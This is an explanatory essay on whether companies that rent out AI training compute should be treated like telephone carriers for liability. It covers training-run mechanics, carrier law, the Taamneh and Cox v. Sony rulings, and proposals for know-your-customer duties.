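# Renting computation to train AI compared with carrying communications

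## A telephone call and a training run: the two services compared

Many companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their models on computers rented from a compute provider, a company that lets others use its machines, here mainly large clusters of AI chips. This raises the question of how far the provider should be responsible for what customers do with those machines. One proposal, the carriage analogy, compares compute providers to telephone and telegraph operators, which have mostly not been held responsible for what their customers say. It holds that a compute provider should be no more responsible for its customers' work than a carrier is for its customers' messages. Opponents reply that a training job, unlike a message, turns its input into something new, a lasting model that people can use to cause harm.

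Both sides rely on a description of what the two services do, and an imprecise description can mislead in either direction. Telephone networks process the signals they carry, and data centers move many customer files in and out unchanged.

### Carrying a call

A caller chooses what number to dial and what to say. The network sets up a path, turns her voice into a signal, carries it to the other end, and turns it back into sound. The company that runs the network is usually a common carrier, a business that must serve the public on equal terms and, in communications, passes on messages that its customers choose.

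In 1996, Congress added a definition of telecommunications to US law. Section 153(50) of U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* defines it as transmission, between points that the user specifies, of information that the user chooses, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". The quoted phrase compares what one person sent with what the other received. It can hardly mean that the signal stays unchanged on the way, since every digital call turns sound into numbers and back again.

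The neighboring definitions attach the carrier's status to an activity, not to a company. A telecommunications service is the offering of such transmission to the public for a fee, whatever the equipment, and the statute treats a telecommunications carrier as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides such a service. A firm can therefore be a carrier when it connects calls and something else when it sells computing. (Offering a capability for "transforming, processing" information comes under a separate heading, information service, and the Federal Communications Commission has had to draw the line between the two.)

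After a call ends, the ordinary network keeps a billing record but nothing of the conversation. A federal rule requires carriers to keep certain details of each toll call for 18 months: the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The rule doesn't require them to keep anything that was said. FindLaw's *Retention of telephone toll records* gives the rule as it stood in January 2025, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of telephone toll records* (2000) has the same wording.

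### Renting out computers

The carriage analogy mainly concerns the most basic form of rented computing, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider rents out raw computing, storage and networking and the customer runs its own software on them. The standard definition comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the agency's glossary entry, *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, the customer can run "arbitrary software", including operating systems. The customer controls the operating systems, storage and applications, and perhaps a few network settings such as firewalls, but not the underlying infrastructure.

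A workload is any job the customer runs on the machines, such as training a model, serving a finished model to users, or running a payroll.

The provider supplies more on a managed training platform than under IaaS. *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker as examples. Such platforms make it easy to launch a training job and spread it over more machines, but the customer gives up some control. Automated features narrow the customer's choice of model design and training settings, and the customer cannot change the provider's methods for passing data between chips while the job runs. Under IaaS the customer has that control, but must decide which machines do which part of the job, choose the software through which the chips communicate, and restart the job after a failure.

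Access to a finished model is a different product. The customer sends a question or a document to a model that is already running and gets its output back, without controlling the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) leaves this service out of its definition of a compute provider. The definition includes managed platforms only where the customer has enough freedom to decide what the hardware does. It also includes companies that mostly supply computing to themselves, such as Meta, so that an AI developer cannot escape a rule by owning its data center.

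In practice, the line between infrastructure and platform services is blurry. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) notes that market studies, policy debates and the industry's own marketing often lump the two together. A provider may rent bare machines to one customer and run much of the training software for another, so a general statement about "the cloud" can be true of one arrangement and false of the other.

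Who controls what is also a matter of contract. Providers set out the split in a document that the industry calls a shared responsibility model, and CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* is a typical one from a company that rents out Nvidia chips. Whatever lies within the client's "absolute control" is the client's responsibility:

- the software and applications it chooses to run, and all its data;
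- the operating systems it installs on virtual servers, with their network and firewall settings.

CoreWeave answers for the buildings, the power supply, the processors, the storage, the network, and the software that it provides for clients to use.

Such a document tells the provider and the customer which of them must secure and maintain each layer, so that neither assumes the other has done it. It cannot settle whether the provider owes anything to a person whom the customer's model later harms. That person has not agreed to the provider's terms, so the question falls to the general law. The document is still useful as a description of who handles what: the customer brings the program and the data, and the provider keeps the machines running.

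### A training run, step by step

A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's numbers, called parameters, on data until the model performs well. Meta described one in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on a family of language models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters. Meta owned the clusters, but a customer renting machines would go through the same steps.

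The first step is loading, in which the developer copies its program and data to storage next to the chips. A language model's data is text that software has split into tokens, pieces of a few characters each. Meta gathered much of its text from the web and filtered out duplicates, junk and pages with a lot of personal information. About half of the tokens in the final mix were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English.

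Next the program sets up the model and gives every parameter a starting value, usually a random one. At this point the model already takes up as much space as it ever will, and it is useless. (A developer can also start from weights that someone else has trained. The run is then shorter, and what it produces is a modified version of an existing model.)

The updates come next and take up nearly all of the time. The chips process a batch of text, and the model predicts each next token. The program compares the predictions with the actual tokens, calculates the small change to each parameter that would have reduced the error, and makes those changes before moving to the next batch. Meta scheduled 1,200,000 of these steps, with batches that grew from 4 million tokens to 16 million. Up to 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI training runs, shared the work and had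 to synchronize after each step.

That last requirement makes a training run fragile, because the failure of a single GPU may force the entire job to restart. So the program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. Each of Meta's GPUs wrote between 1 MB and 4 GB at every save. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, and attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled almost all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

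If a GPU failed during a training run on rented machines, two companies would share the work of recovering. Under terms like CoreWeave's, the provider is responsible for the failed GPU. Canini and colleagues describe infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as leaving the customer to get the job running again. A provider can therefore spend weeks replacing parts during a training run without ever opening the model.

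The last step is to store the result. Meta averaged several late checkpoints to get the final base model, then put it through six further rounds of training on example answers and human preferences, which taught it to follow instructions. This produced the final model weights, a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy and run elsewhere. Meta published its file. A customer on a rented cluster would more likely download its own, or leave it with the provider and start serving users. The download looks just like carriage, since the same bytes leave one place and arrive in another, but the provider's chips had to produce those bytes first.

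### One call and one run in numbers

An hour's call on a classic digital line carries about 29 MB of speech in each direction. The coding standard for telephone speech is G.711, and the International Telecommunication Union's page for it, *Pulse code modulation (PCM) of voice frequencies* (1988), still lists it as in force. The equipment measures the sound wave 8,000 times a second and records each measurement in 8 bits. That makes 64,000 bits a second, the rate that TTC's *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies*, the Japanese version of the standard, also gives. Over 3,600 seconds, one speaker's voice comes to 230.4 million bits, or 28.8 million bytes, and the same data comes out at the other end. A 2009 annex lets networks compress the data on the way, but the compression is lossless, so the far end still gets the original numbers.

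For a training run the usual measure is the amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and developers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into computing the model's prediction, and about four go into computing the correction. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses the same rule to compare more than a dozen openly available models.

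Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same figure. In Meta's largest configuration, each GPU sustained about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 16,384 GPUs would need about 67 days for the whole training run if nothing broke, and about six seconds for a single update on a full-size batch.

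The weights are small by comparison. At two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB. This is consistent with Meta later running the model in a two-byte format across two machines, since a server like those it trained on, with eight 80 GB GPUs, has only 640 GB of GPU memory.

Meta's tokens averaged 3.94 characters on a sample of English. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens would be about 61 trillion characters, or 61 terabytes of plain text, though the average for the whole mix surely differed somewhat. The input was then roughly 75 times the size of the output, while the call's input and output were the same size. The training run's output is also a different kind of thing from its input. Nobody can read the 810 GB file as text, but the right software can use it to answer questions that appear nowhere in the 61 terabytes.

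| | One side of an hour's call | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes in | 29 MB of coded speech | about 61 TB of text, plus the training program |
| Comes out | the same 29 MB | 810 GB of model weights |
| Takes | 1 hour | about 67 days at full speed |
| Arithmetic | incidental | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Most of the models that *UberWeb* lists needed far less computation than Llama, between about 2 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. File size is also not a reliable measure of the computation used in training. Trinity Large, also on that list, has 400 billion parameters, but it is a type of model that uses only some of them for each token, in this case 13 billion. At two bytes each, its weights would fill about 800 GB, nearly as much as Llama's, yet its training took an estimated 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of Llama's.

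### Where the two services differ

The two services differ in several ways, and people on either side of the dispute disagree about how much each difference matters. A carrier delivers what it received, while a training run turns data into a model. A call leaves the carrier with a billing record, whereas the model can outlast the customer's contract and leave the provider's premises. An hour is long for a call, but a large training run can occupy the same machines for months, while the provider keeps supplying power and replacing parts.

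The two services also differ in their customers. Under the U.S. Code, a telecommunications service is offered to the public at large, or to classes of users so broad that it is effectively available to the public. Compute providers also have many customers, but few train at the scale of the Llama run. Heim and colleagues are concerned with workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Supply is concentrated too, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together holding two-thirds of the cloud market by Ramzanali's count. A provider that takes on a frontier training run is dealing with a large account, probably one it negotiated in person, whereas a telephone company connects millions of strangers.

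Finally, the two companies differ in what they can see. The carrier's billing record shows who rang whom, when and for how long. A compute provider has billing data and basic technical readings of how hard its hardware is working, but, as Heim and colleagues point out, it cannot check details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data.

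## What carriers answer for, and the case for treating compute providers the same way

American law makes carriers liable for their customers' messages in only a few situations and requires them to cut customers off in a few others. Treating compute providers the same way would give them the same limited liability and duties, so supporters of the carriage analogy are asking for less than complete immunity.

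### What a carrier answers for

Many of the rules come from defamation cases over telegrams and telephone calls. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law that courts often follow, sets the general standard in section 581. A person who only delivers or transmits someone else's defamatory statement is liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that it is defamatory.

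Section 612 gives extra protection to a public utility with a duty to transmit messages. The utility may send a message that it knows to be false and defamatory, unless the sender had no privilege to make the statement and the employee who handled the message knew or had reason to know this. A privilege is a legally recognized reason for saying something damaging. For instance, a merchant may have a privilege when he wires his partner that a customer is a swindler and honestly believes it. A telegraph clerk who doubts the accusation can still send the telegram without investigating.

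Telephone companies are even less exposed to liability, because no employee handles the words. Under a comment to section 581, a company that merely supplies equipment for others to use does not publish their statements. New York's highest court took the same view in *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974). A man named Jackson had leased equipment from the telephone company to play recorded messages to callers. He told radio listeners to call two numbers, where they heard accusations against Anderson, a bishop. Anderson complained to the company, which left the service running. He sued the company and lost.

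Judge Gabrielli, who agreed with the result, compared the telephone company to firms that lease office machines. IBM would not be liable for a libel typed on one of its leased typewriters, he reasoned, nor Xerox for one copied on a leased photocopier, even if the firm had notice. This comparison may help compute providers more than anything about phone calls, because a typewriter, like a rented chip, produces something that the customer takes away. But unlike IBM and Xerox, the telephone company was a public utility, which had to let the public use its equipment for any lawful purpose.

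Carriers also have a duty to serve. Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, finds three core elements in the communications statute and court decisions: a carrier must serve on reasonable request, must not discriminate unreasonably, and must charge just and reasonable rates. Courts have also looked at how a company deals with customers. A business that decides case by case whether and on what terms to serve someone isn't a common carrier.

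Courts imposed the duty on different businesses for different reasons. Ray, in *Off the Rails*, traces it for older carriers and innkeepers to the vulnerability of travelers and shippers to exploitation by unscrupulous carriers. Telegraph and telephone companies owed it because they had accepted a public privilege, the power to take land for their lines. The Supreme Court declined to treat telegraph companies as carriers of property, which owed a strict duty of care for what they carried. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, denies that any broadly applicable law of common carriage exists. On his account, the rules come from separate regimes, each shaped by the technology of its time. Anyone who borrows "the carrier's position" therefore has to say which rules they mean.

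The federal wiretap statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2511, also limits when carriers can listen in. It lets a telephone company's staff intercept a call when they must do so to provide the service or protect the company's property, but it forbids random monitoring except for mechanical and quality checks. A telephone company therefore could not legally police its customers' conversations, and it would be odd to blame it for failing to.

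The clearest exception concerns gambling. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1084(d), a law enforcement agency can notify a carrier in writing that a customer is using a line, or will use it, to send or receive illegal gambling information across state or national borders. The carrier must then give the subscriber reasonable notice and cut off the line. It owes no damages for complying, and the subscriber can ask a court to restore service. The carrier does not have to decide for itself whether a customer is a bookmaker. Carriers also have separate duties to help stop illegal robocalls and to build in wiretap access for the police. Online services have their own safe harbors, including one in copyright law for internet providers that cut off repeat infringers.

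Under the defamation and gambling rules, a carrier sometimes has to act on what it learns about a particular message or line, but it doesn't have to seek out that information.

### Who makes the argument

The groups that have argued hardest for limited responsibility have mostly focused on internet access and social media. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), record companies tried to hold an internet provider liable for its subscribers' music piracy. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Internet Society and Public Knowledge filed briefs supporting the provider. So did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and Google, one of the three largest cloud companies.

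Three years earlier, the Court had decided a suit against Twitter, Facebook and Google by relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack. The trade groups that backed the companies included the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which represents hosting firms and data centers. In its brief, Twitter (2022) described its offerings as "generic, widely available services". A compute provider could describe an ordinary IaaS account in the same words.

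Some infrastructure companies have explicitly compared themselves to telephone companies. In August 2022, Cloudflare, whose network protects websites from attack, argued that telephone companies don't cut off customers for saying hateful things and that security services shouldn't either. Within days it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment, citing an immediate threat to human life. Cloudflare also did not apply the comparison to everything it sold, and it set stricter rules for websites it hosted than for those it only protected.

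In 2024, the Commerce Department brought the dispute to rented computing when it proposed that infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The court briefs were not about training clusters, so applying their reasoning to such clusters takes a further step.

### Five arguments for the carriage analogy

The first argument is that the service is general-purpose. The same chips can train a fraud tool one month and a translation model the next. If a product has many lawful uses, nobody can infer from a sale alone what the seller wants a particular buyer to do with it. Renting out chips therefore doesn't by itself make the provider a participant in a customer's wrongdoing.

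This is a good defense of the business as a whole, but it helps much less once the provider has learned something about a particular customer, because other customers' innocent projects don't change what that customer is doing.

Supporters also argue that responsibility for an act belongs mainly to whoever chose it. Under IaaS, the customer chooses the data and the training program and decides what to do with the model, so supporters conclude that the customer should answer for it. CoreWeave divides responsibilities in the same way.

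The argument weakens as the provider does more, for example by running a managed platform. Even if the provider rents out only bare machines, showing that the customer is mainly responsible doesn't clear the provider. A getaway driver is punished even though he doesn't choose the bank or hold the gun. To rule out any responsibility for the provider, supporters must also argue that its help is innocent, which usually means it doesn't know what the help is for.

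The argument from ignorance is that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a wrong he didn't know about and couldn't reasonably have discovered. A provider that can't see a customer's code or data can't tell a harmful training run from a harmless one. By this argument, it should be no more responsible for harmful runs than a telephone company is for conspiracies planned over its lines.

This argument depends on a factual claim about what providers can see, which may be true of some customers and false of others. It also doesn't cover a provider that someone has told about a customer's misuse. For example, a bank's fraud team might send a cloud company evidence that a named account is training a system to imitate the voices of the bank's customers. The cloud company could then no longer say it didn't know, though it could still say it was unable to check.

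#### Snooping and refusing

Civil-liberties groups tend to worry most about how providers would react to being liable. A provider that might have to pay for its customers' wrongs can protect itself by inspecting their work or by refusing customers who look risky. Inspection exposes lawful customers' trade secrets and any personal data they use, and refusal denies computing to people who have done nothing wrong. If either harm is greater than the harm that liability prevents, the provider should not be liable.

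The refusal half can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a provider earns a margin *m* on each customer, a fraction *p* of its customers will cause serious harm, and the provider would owe damages *L* for each one that does. If it can't tell the customers apart, it will refuse the whole group when

$$p \times L > m$$

In a hypothetical case, a provider earns a margin of $1 million on each customer, and one customer in 400 causes harm for which the provider owes $500 million in damages. The expected damages are $1.25 million per customer, which is more than the margin, so the provider turns away all 400. If each of the 399 lawful customers would have gained $5 million from its project, turning them all away loses about $2 billion of value to prevent $500 million of harm. The provider ignores that loss because it would not have received most of the value.

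Rather than refuse customers, the provider could raise its price. An extra $250,000 from each customer would let it break even, and a customer that stands to gain $5 million would gladly pay. The provider would have reason to refuse only if something prevented this. It may be unable to estimate *p* or *L*, or to find an insurer willing to do so, and a university laboratory may have no extra money. These obstacles are plausible for a new kind of harm, but an advocate of the over-refusal argument has to show that they exist.

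*Cox* illustrates how large the liability can be, though it doesn't prove that liability makes companies refuse too many people. The jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each. In roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices of apparent infringement. Some internet connections serve a whole dormitory, hospital or military base, so cutting one off for a single user's piracy would punish hundreds of other people. Yet by the record companies' count, Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it.

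The privacy half of the argument is stronger against some duties than others. To check what a training run is for, a provider might have to read the customer's program and data, which would be close to the random monitoring that telephone companies aren't allowed to do. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is and who owns or controls it, doesn't require the provider to read anything on the machines. It still reduces privacy, since some lawful customers want to stay anonymous.

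#### The developer is better placed

The last argument is that responsibility does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm with the least expense and disruption. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, add safeguards and decide whether to release it. A provider's main option is to switch the machines off, which also stops the useful parts of the project. So the law should hold the developer responsible.

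This argument is stronger for large training runs than it was for music piracy. Record companies went after internet providers because suing millions of individual file-sharers did little good, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged. The developers that rent thousands of chips for months are few, rich and usually easy to find. But the argument fails when the developer hides behind a shell company, is beyond the reach of the courts, or intends the harm. A fraudster training a voice-cloning system won't add safeguards against fraud, so the provider may be the only party both able and willing to stop it.

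### When a general service becomes help in a wrong

None of the five arguments requires a compute provider to be a common carrier in law. They belong to a wider debate about secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. In two recent Supreme Court cases on how that liability applies to companies serving millions of people, the companies won without relying on carrier status.

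#### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. ISIS had used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and the family argued that the companies knew this and did too little about it. The family relied on a 2016 statute that lets victims sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" an act of international terrorism.

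The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), it started from three elements that an earlier appeals court had drawn from the common law:

- the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused an injury;
- the defendant was generally aware of having a role in wrongful activity;
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

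The family had alleged enough to meet the first two. ISIS carried out the attack, and the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities. But the Court found no knowing and substantial help with the nightclub attack. The family did not claim that ISIS had used the platforms to plan it, or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. The recommendation algorithms matched any content with any user likely to view it, so the Court regarded them as part of the infrastructure.

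Under this test, the less a defendant helped, the more the plaintiff has to show about the defendant's state of mind, and the reverse. Courthouse News quotes a related passage, under which courts should demand more proof of intentional aid when the link between defendant and wrong is weaker. The companies had mostly failed to act, which the Court called passive nonfeasance, and a plaintiff needs strong evidence of both knowledge and assistance to hold a defendant liable for that. The family had also identified no legal duty to cut off customers who misuse a communication service. The Court added that even if such a duty existed, breaking it would not have turned such distant inaction into help with the attack.

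The Court itself used the comparison with carriers. In a passage quoted by Reason, it wrote that internet and cell service providers don't generally "incur culpability merely for providing their services to the public writ large". Nobody would normally accuse a phone company of aiding a drug deal that its customers arranged by phone, even if its conference-call feature made the deal easier. The Court defined aiding and abetting as conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing, and *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, notes that the Court presented this as the phrase's meaning in this statute "as elsewhere". That wording gives compute providers a good reason to cite the case.

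#### *Cox v. Sony*

The Court heard *Cox* in December 2025 and decided it on March 25, 2026. Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal uploads and downloads to particular connections and notify Cox. They argued that Cox had contributed to piracy by continuing to serve connections it knew people were using for it. A jury agreed. The appeals court upheld that finding but ordered a new decision on damages.

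All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that the provider of a service is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove the intent in one of two ways:

- the provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts;
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

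Two older cases illustrate the difference. In *Grokster* (2005), file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a tool for copying music and films illegally, and the Court allowed a jury to find them liable. In the Betamax case (1984), Sony, then the defendant, had sold a video recorder that people could use to pirate programs. Selling it was not contributory infringement, because people could also use it lawfully to record a program and watch it later. Cox sold ordinary internet access and did not encourage infringement, and knowing that some subscribers would infringe was not enough to make it liable.

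Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement under ordinary common-law principles. Those principles also require intent, but a court can sometimes infer it from what a defendant knew. If a man gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will use it to shoot somebody, the law can treat him as having intended the shooting even if he didn't want it.

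Under her approach, Cox won because of an "informational gap". A notice identified the connection but not the person using it, who might be a teenager in the house or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to smaller internet companies with thousands of customers. She compared these companies to the middlemen in *Smith & Wesson* (2025), in which Mexico failed to hold American gun makers liable for sales that eventually supplied drug cartels.

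She objected mainly to how far the majority's rule would go. Under that rule, she wrote, an internet provider isn't liable for serving a company that it knows runs a website containing only pirated material, or for selling to a man who walks in and explains that another provider cut him off for years of piracy. She added that the ruling makes the copyright safe harbor pointless, since a provider that isn't liable doesn't need a defense. The majority answered that the safe harbor had only created defenses and had never made anyone liable.

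Lawyers have read the decision broadly. Ochoa (2026) says in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a test that made knowledge of infringement plus a material contribution to it enough for liability. Holland & Knight (2026) suggests that the decision may also have ruled out aiding-and-abetting claims. According to the ABA Journal, Cox said the ruling confirmed that internet providers are "not copyright police", while the record industry's trade association urged lawmakers to look closely at its effects.

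| | *Taamneh* | *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's wrong | a terrorist attack | music piracy |
| Source of the rule | a statute on aiding and abetting terrorism | court decisions on copyright |
| What a plaintiff must prove | knowing and substantial help that amounts to culpable participation | intent, through inducement or a service tailored to infringement |
| Whether knowledge alone is enough | no, though more knowledge can make up for less help | no |

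### How far the two rulings reach a training cluster

*Cox* is most relevant to rented computing when the customer infringes copyright. Suppose a developer copies pirated books onto a rented cluster and trains a language model on them, and a court finds the copying unlawful. The publishers might also sue the provider. The cluster plainly has substantial lawful uses, so unless the provider had encouraged the copying, the majority's rule would protect the provider even if the publishers had notified it of the copying.

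For most other harms *Cox* is only an analogy. It interprets federal copyright law, and a state court deciding an ordinary injury claim doesn't have to adopt its two-part test. *Taamneh* is a better guide for such claims because the Court based it on general common-law principles. Under those principles, a provider that knows or helps a great deal faces a greater risk of liability than it would under *Cox*.

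A training run would not look quite like a social-media account under *Taamneh*. To judge whether help was substantial, the Court used six factors:

- the nature of the act that the defendant assisted;
- the amount of help;
- whether the defendant was present at the time;
- its relation to the wrongdoer;
- its state of mind;
- how long the help lasted.

A provider that runs thousands of chips for one developer over several months gives far more help, for longer, than Twitter gave any one user. It may also have negotiated the contract in person, whereas the platforms dealt with most of their users at arm's length and were largely indifferent to them. But training usually ends well before anyone misuses the model, and the person who misuses it may have downloaded it from somebody else. The provider's connection to the specific wrong would then be remote, as the platforms' connection to the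 nightclub attack was. The connection is closer if the training itself is unlawful, or if the provider later hosts the finished model for a customer it knows is using it for fraud.

Both rulings also refer to services offered to the public. Under *Cox*, a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public", and in *Taamneh* it mattered that ISIS had received no special treatment. A small IaaS account opened with a credit card easily fits that description, but a cluster that a provider designs for a single developer, with its own engineers on call, fits it less well. Customization alone wouldn't make the provider liable, however, because the question under *Cox* is whether the service is tailored to infringement, and a cluster built for one developer can still train lawful models.

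Compute providers also usually know more than Cox did about who is using their service. Cox couldn't tell which member of a household had downloaded a song, but a provider that rents out a large cluster normally has a contract with a named company. It still may not know what that company is doing, and under Justice Sotomayor's approach, knowing the customer's identity would not be enough on its own. If the provider sells through a reseller, it may not know who the final user is, which would put it in much the same position as the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson*.

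The two decisions are about paying damages for someone else's wrong. They don't address claims that a provider was itself careless, and they don't prevent Congress from requiring providers to check customers or cut them off. One reason the *Cox* majority gave was that Congress ordinarily says so expressly when it wants to make one person liable for another's conduct. A statute modeled on the gambling rule, for example, could require a compute provider to stop a named customer's training run after written notice from an agency, and protect the provider from damages for obeying. The statute could also penalize the provider for ignoring the notice, without requiring proof that it aided the customer's wrong.

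## The case that providers of training compute should bear more than carriers

Under a cut-off notice of that kind, a provider would not have to act until an agency wrote to it. Some researchers want providers to act earlier, by identifying their largest customers and tracking how much computing they use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to run KYC checks on anyone renting enough computing to train a leading AI model. A year later, Heim and colleagues went further, arguing that providers should have "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" connected with the AI that their customers develop and run.

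Most later proposals to give compute providers such duties derive from these two papers, although Egan and Heim acknowledge that Microsoft had already called for a KYC scheme. They worried about public safety and about a gap in US export controls, which kept Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them over the internet. They advised against a ban on renting, partly because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall an exported one.

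### What became of the policies behind the proposals

Both papers built on US policies that have since changed. In 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required AI developers to report their own large training runs. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to implement both orders' requirements for providers.

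Under the proposal, a provider had to report a foreign customer's large training run if the provider had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a run, which the department could infer from willful blindness, so a provider could not escape the duty by choosing not to find out.

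Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to Cahill (2026) in *AI Legal Watch*. That removed one of the two orders behind the proposed rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the rule from March 2025.

Customer checks returned in a different form in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use goods, issued a remote access rule. The rule requires licenses where overseas data centers give large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks those data centers run on their customers.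 The rule does not create the general scheme that Egan and Heim wanted, which would also have covered American customers.

### The argument for duties on providers

Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes thousands of specialized chips working together. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this reliance on chips helps regulators. Chips are physical objects that a government can find and count, and their owner can keep other people from using them, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models.

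Few companies can supply a cluster suitable for frontier training, and few customers rent one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The models they train may be dangerous. Egan and Heim's examples include automated cyberattacks and help for non-experts in designing biological weapons. Providers already know how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it, and they can cut a customer off. Duties on providers would therefore cover the most worrying projects and leave nearly all other customers alone.

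This reasoning treats the amount of computing as a sign of danger, but it is an imperfect one. Egan and Heim concede that some small, specialized models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Their scheme would miss these models, and they think lowering the threshold enough to catch them would produce too much information to be useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a further objection, that control through cloud companies is partly obsolete because anyone can download the weights of some capable models and run them elsewhere. This is a serious problem for supervising how people use models, but a smaller one for supervising frontier training, which still takes a large cluster.

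### Fault and convenience

Some premises of this argument help to show that a provider is morally responsible for what its customers do, while others show only that the provider is a convenient place for the government to apply a rule.

| Premise | Bearing on moral responsibility | Bearing on regulatory convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training needs a large cluster | the provider gives substantial help | the work is hard to hide |
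| Few providers and few customers | none by itself | few companies to regulate |
| The models may be dangerous | a reason to take care over whom to help | makes regulation worth its cost |
| Providers hold usage records and control access | some, if the records point to a wrong | makes the duty cheap to perform |

Convenience can justify imposing a duty on someone who has done nothing wrong. Employers withhold income tax from wages because collecting it from them is easier than collecting it from every worker, and this does not make them responsible for their workers' tax evasion. A compute provider's duty to keep records could be justified in the same way. The government could fine a provider for failing to keep them even if nobody had been hurt, but a provider that kept them properly would have met its duty even if a customer's model later caused a disaster.

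Supporters of the carriage analogy mostly argue that the provider isn't at fault, because the customer chose the project and the provider didn't know what it was for. Even if both points are true, the provider can still have a duty to keep records. Their concerns about snooping and about refusing lawful customers are harder to answer, because the duty itself creates these problems, whatever its justification.

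Heim and colleagues claim that providers have ethical as well as legal responsibilities, but most of their paper is about how useful providers could be. They come closest to an argument from fault when they call providers "both intermediaries and agents". A provider passes on computing power made with other companies' hardware, but it also sets prices, selects its customers and offers them different services. A common carrier has much less freedom to choose whom it serves. Heim and colleagues use this difference to argue that governments should supervise providers, not that providers should pay for what their customers' models do.

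Convenience also justifies a duty on providers only as long as the duty works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others, perhaps in different countries, and that cloud records don't cover machines a developer owns. If enough developers avoided the duty in these ways, the burden on providers would do little for safety.

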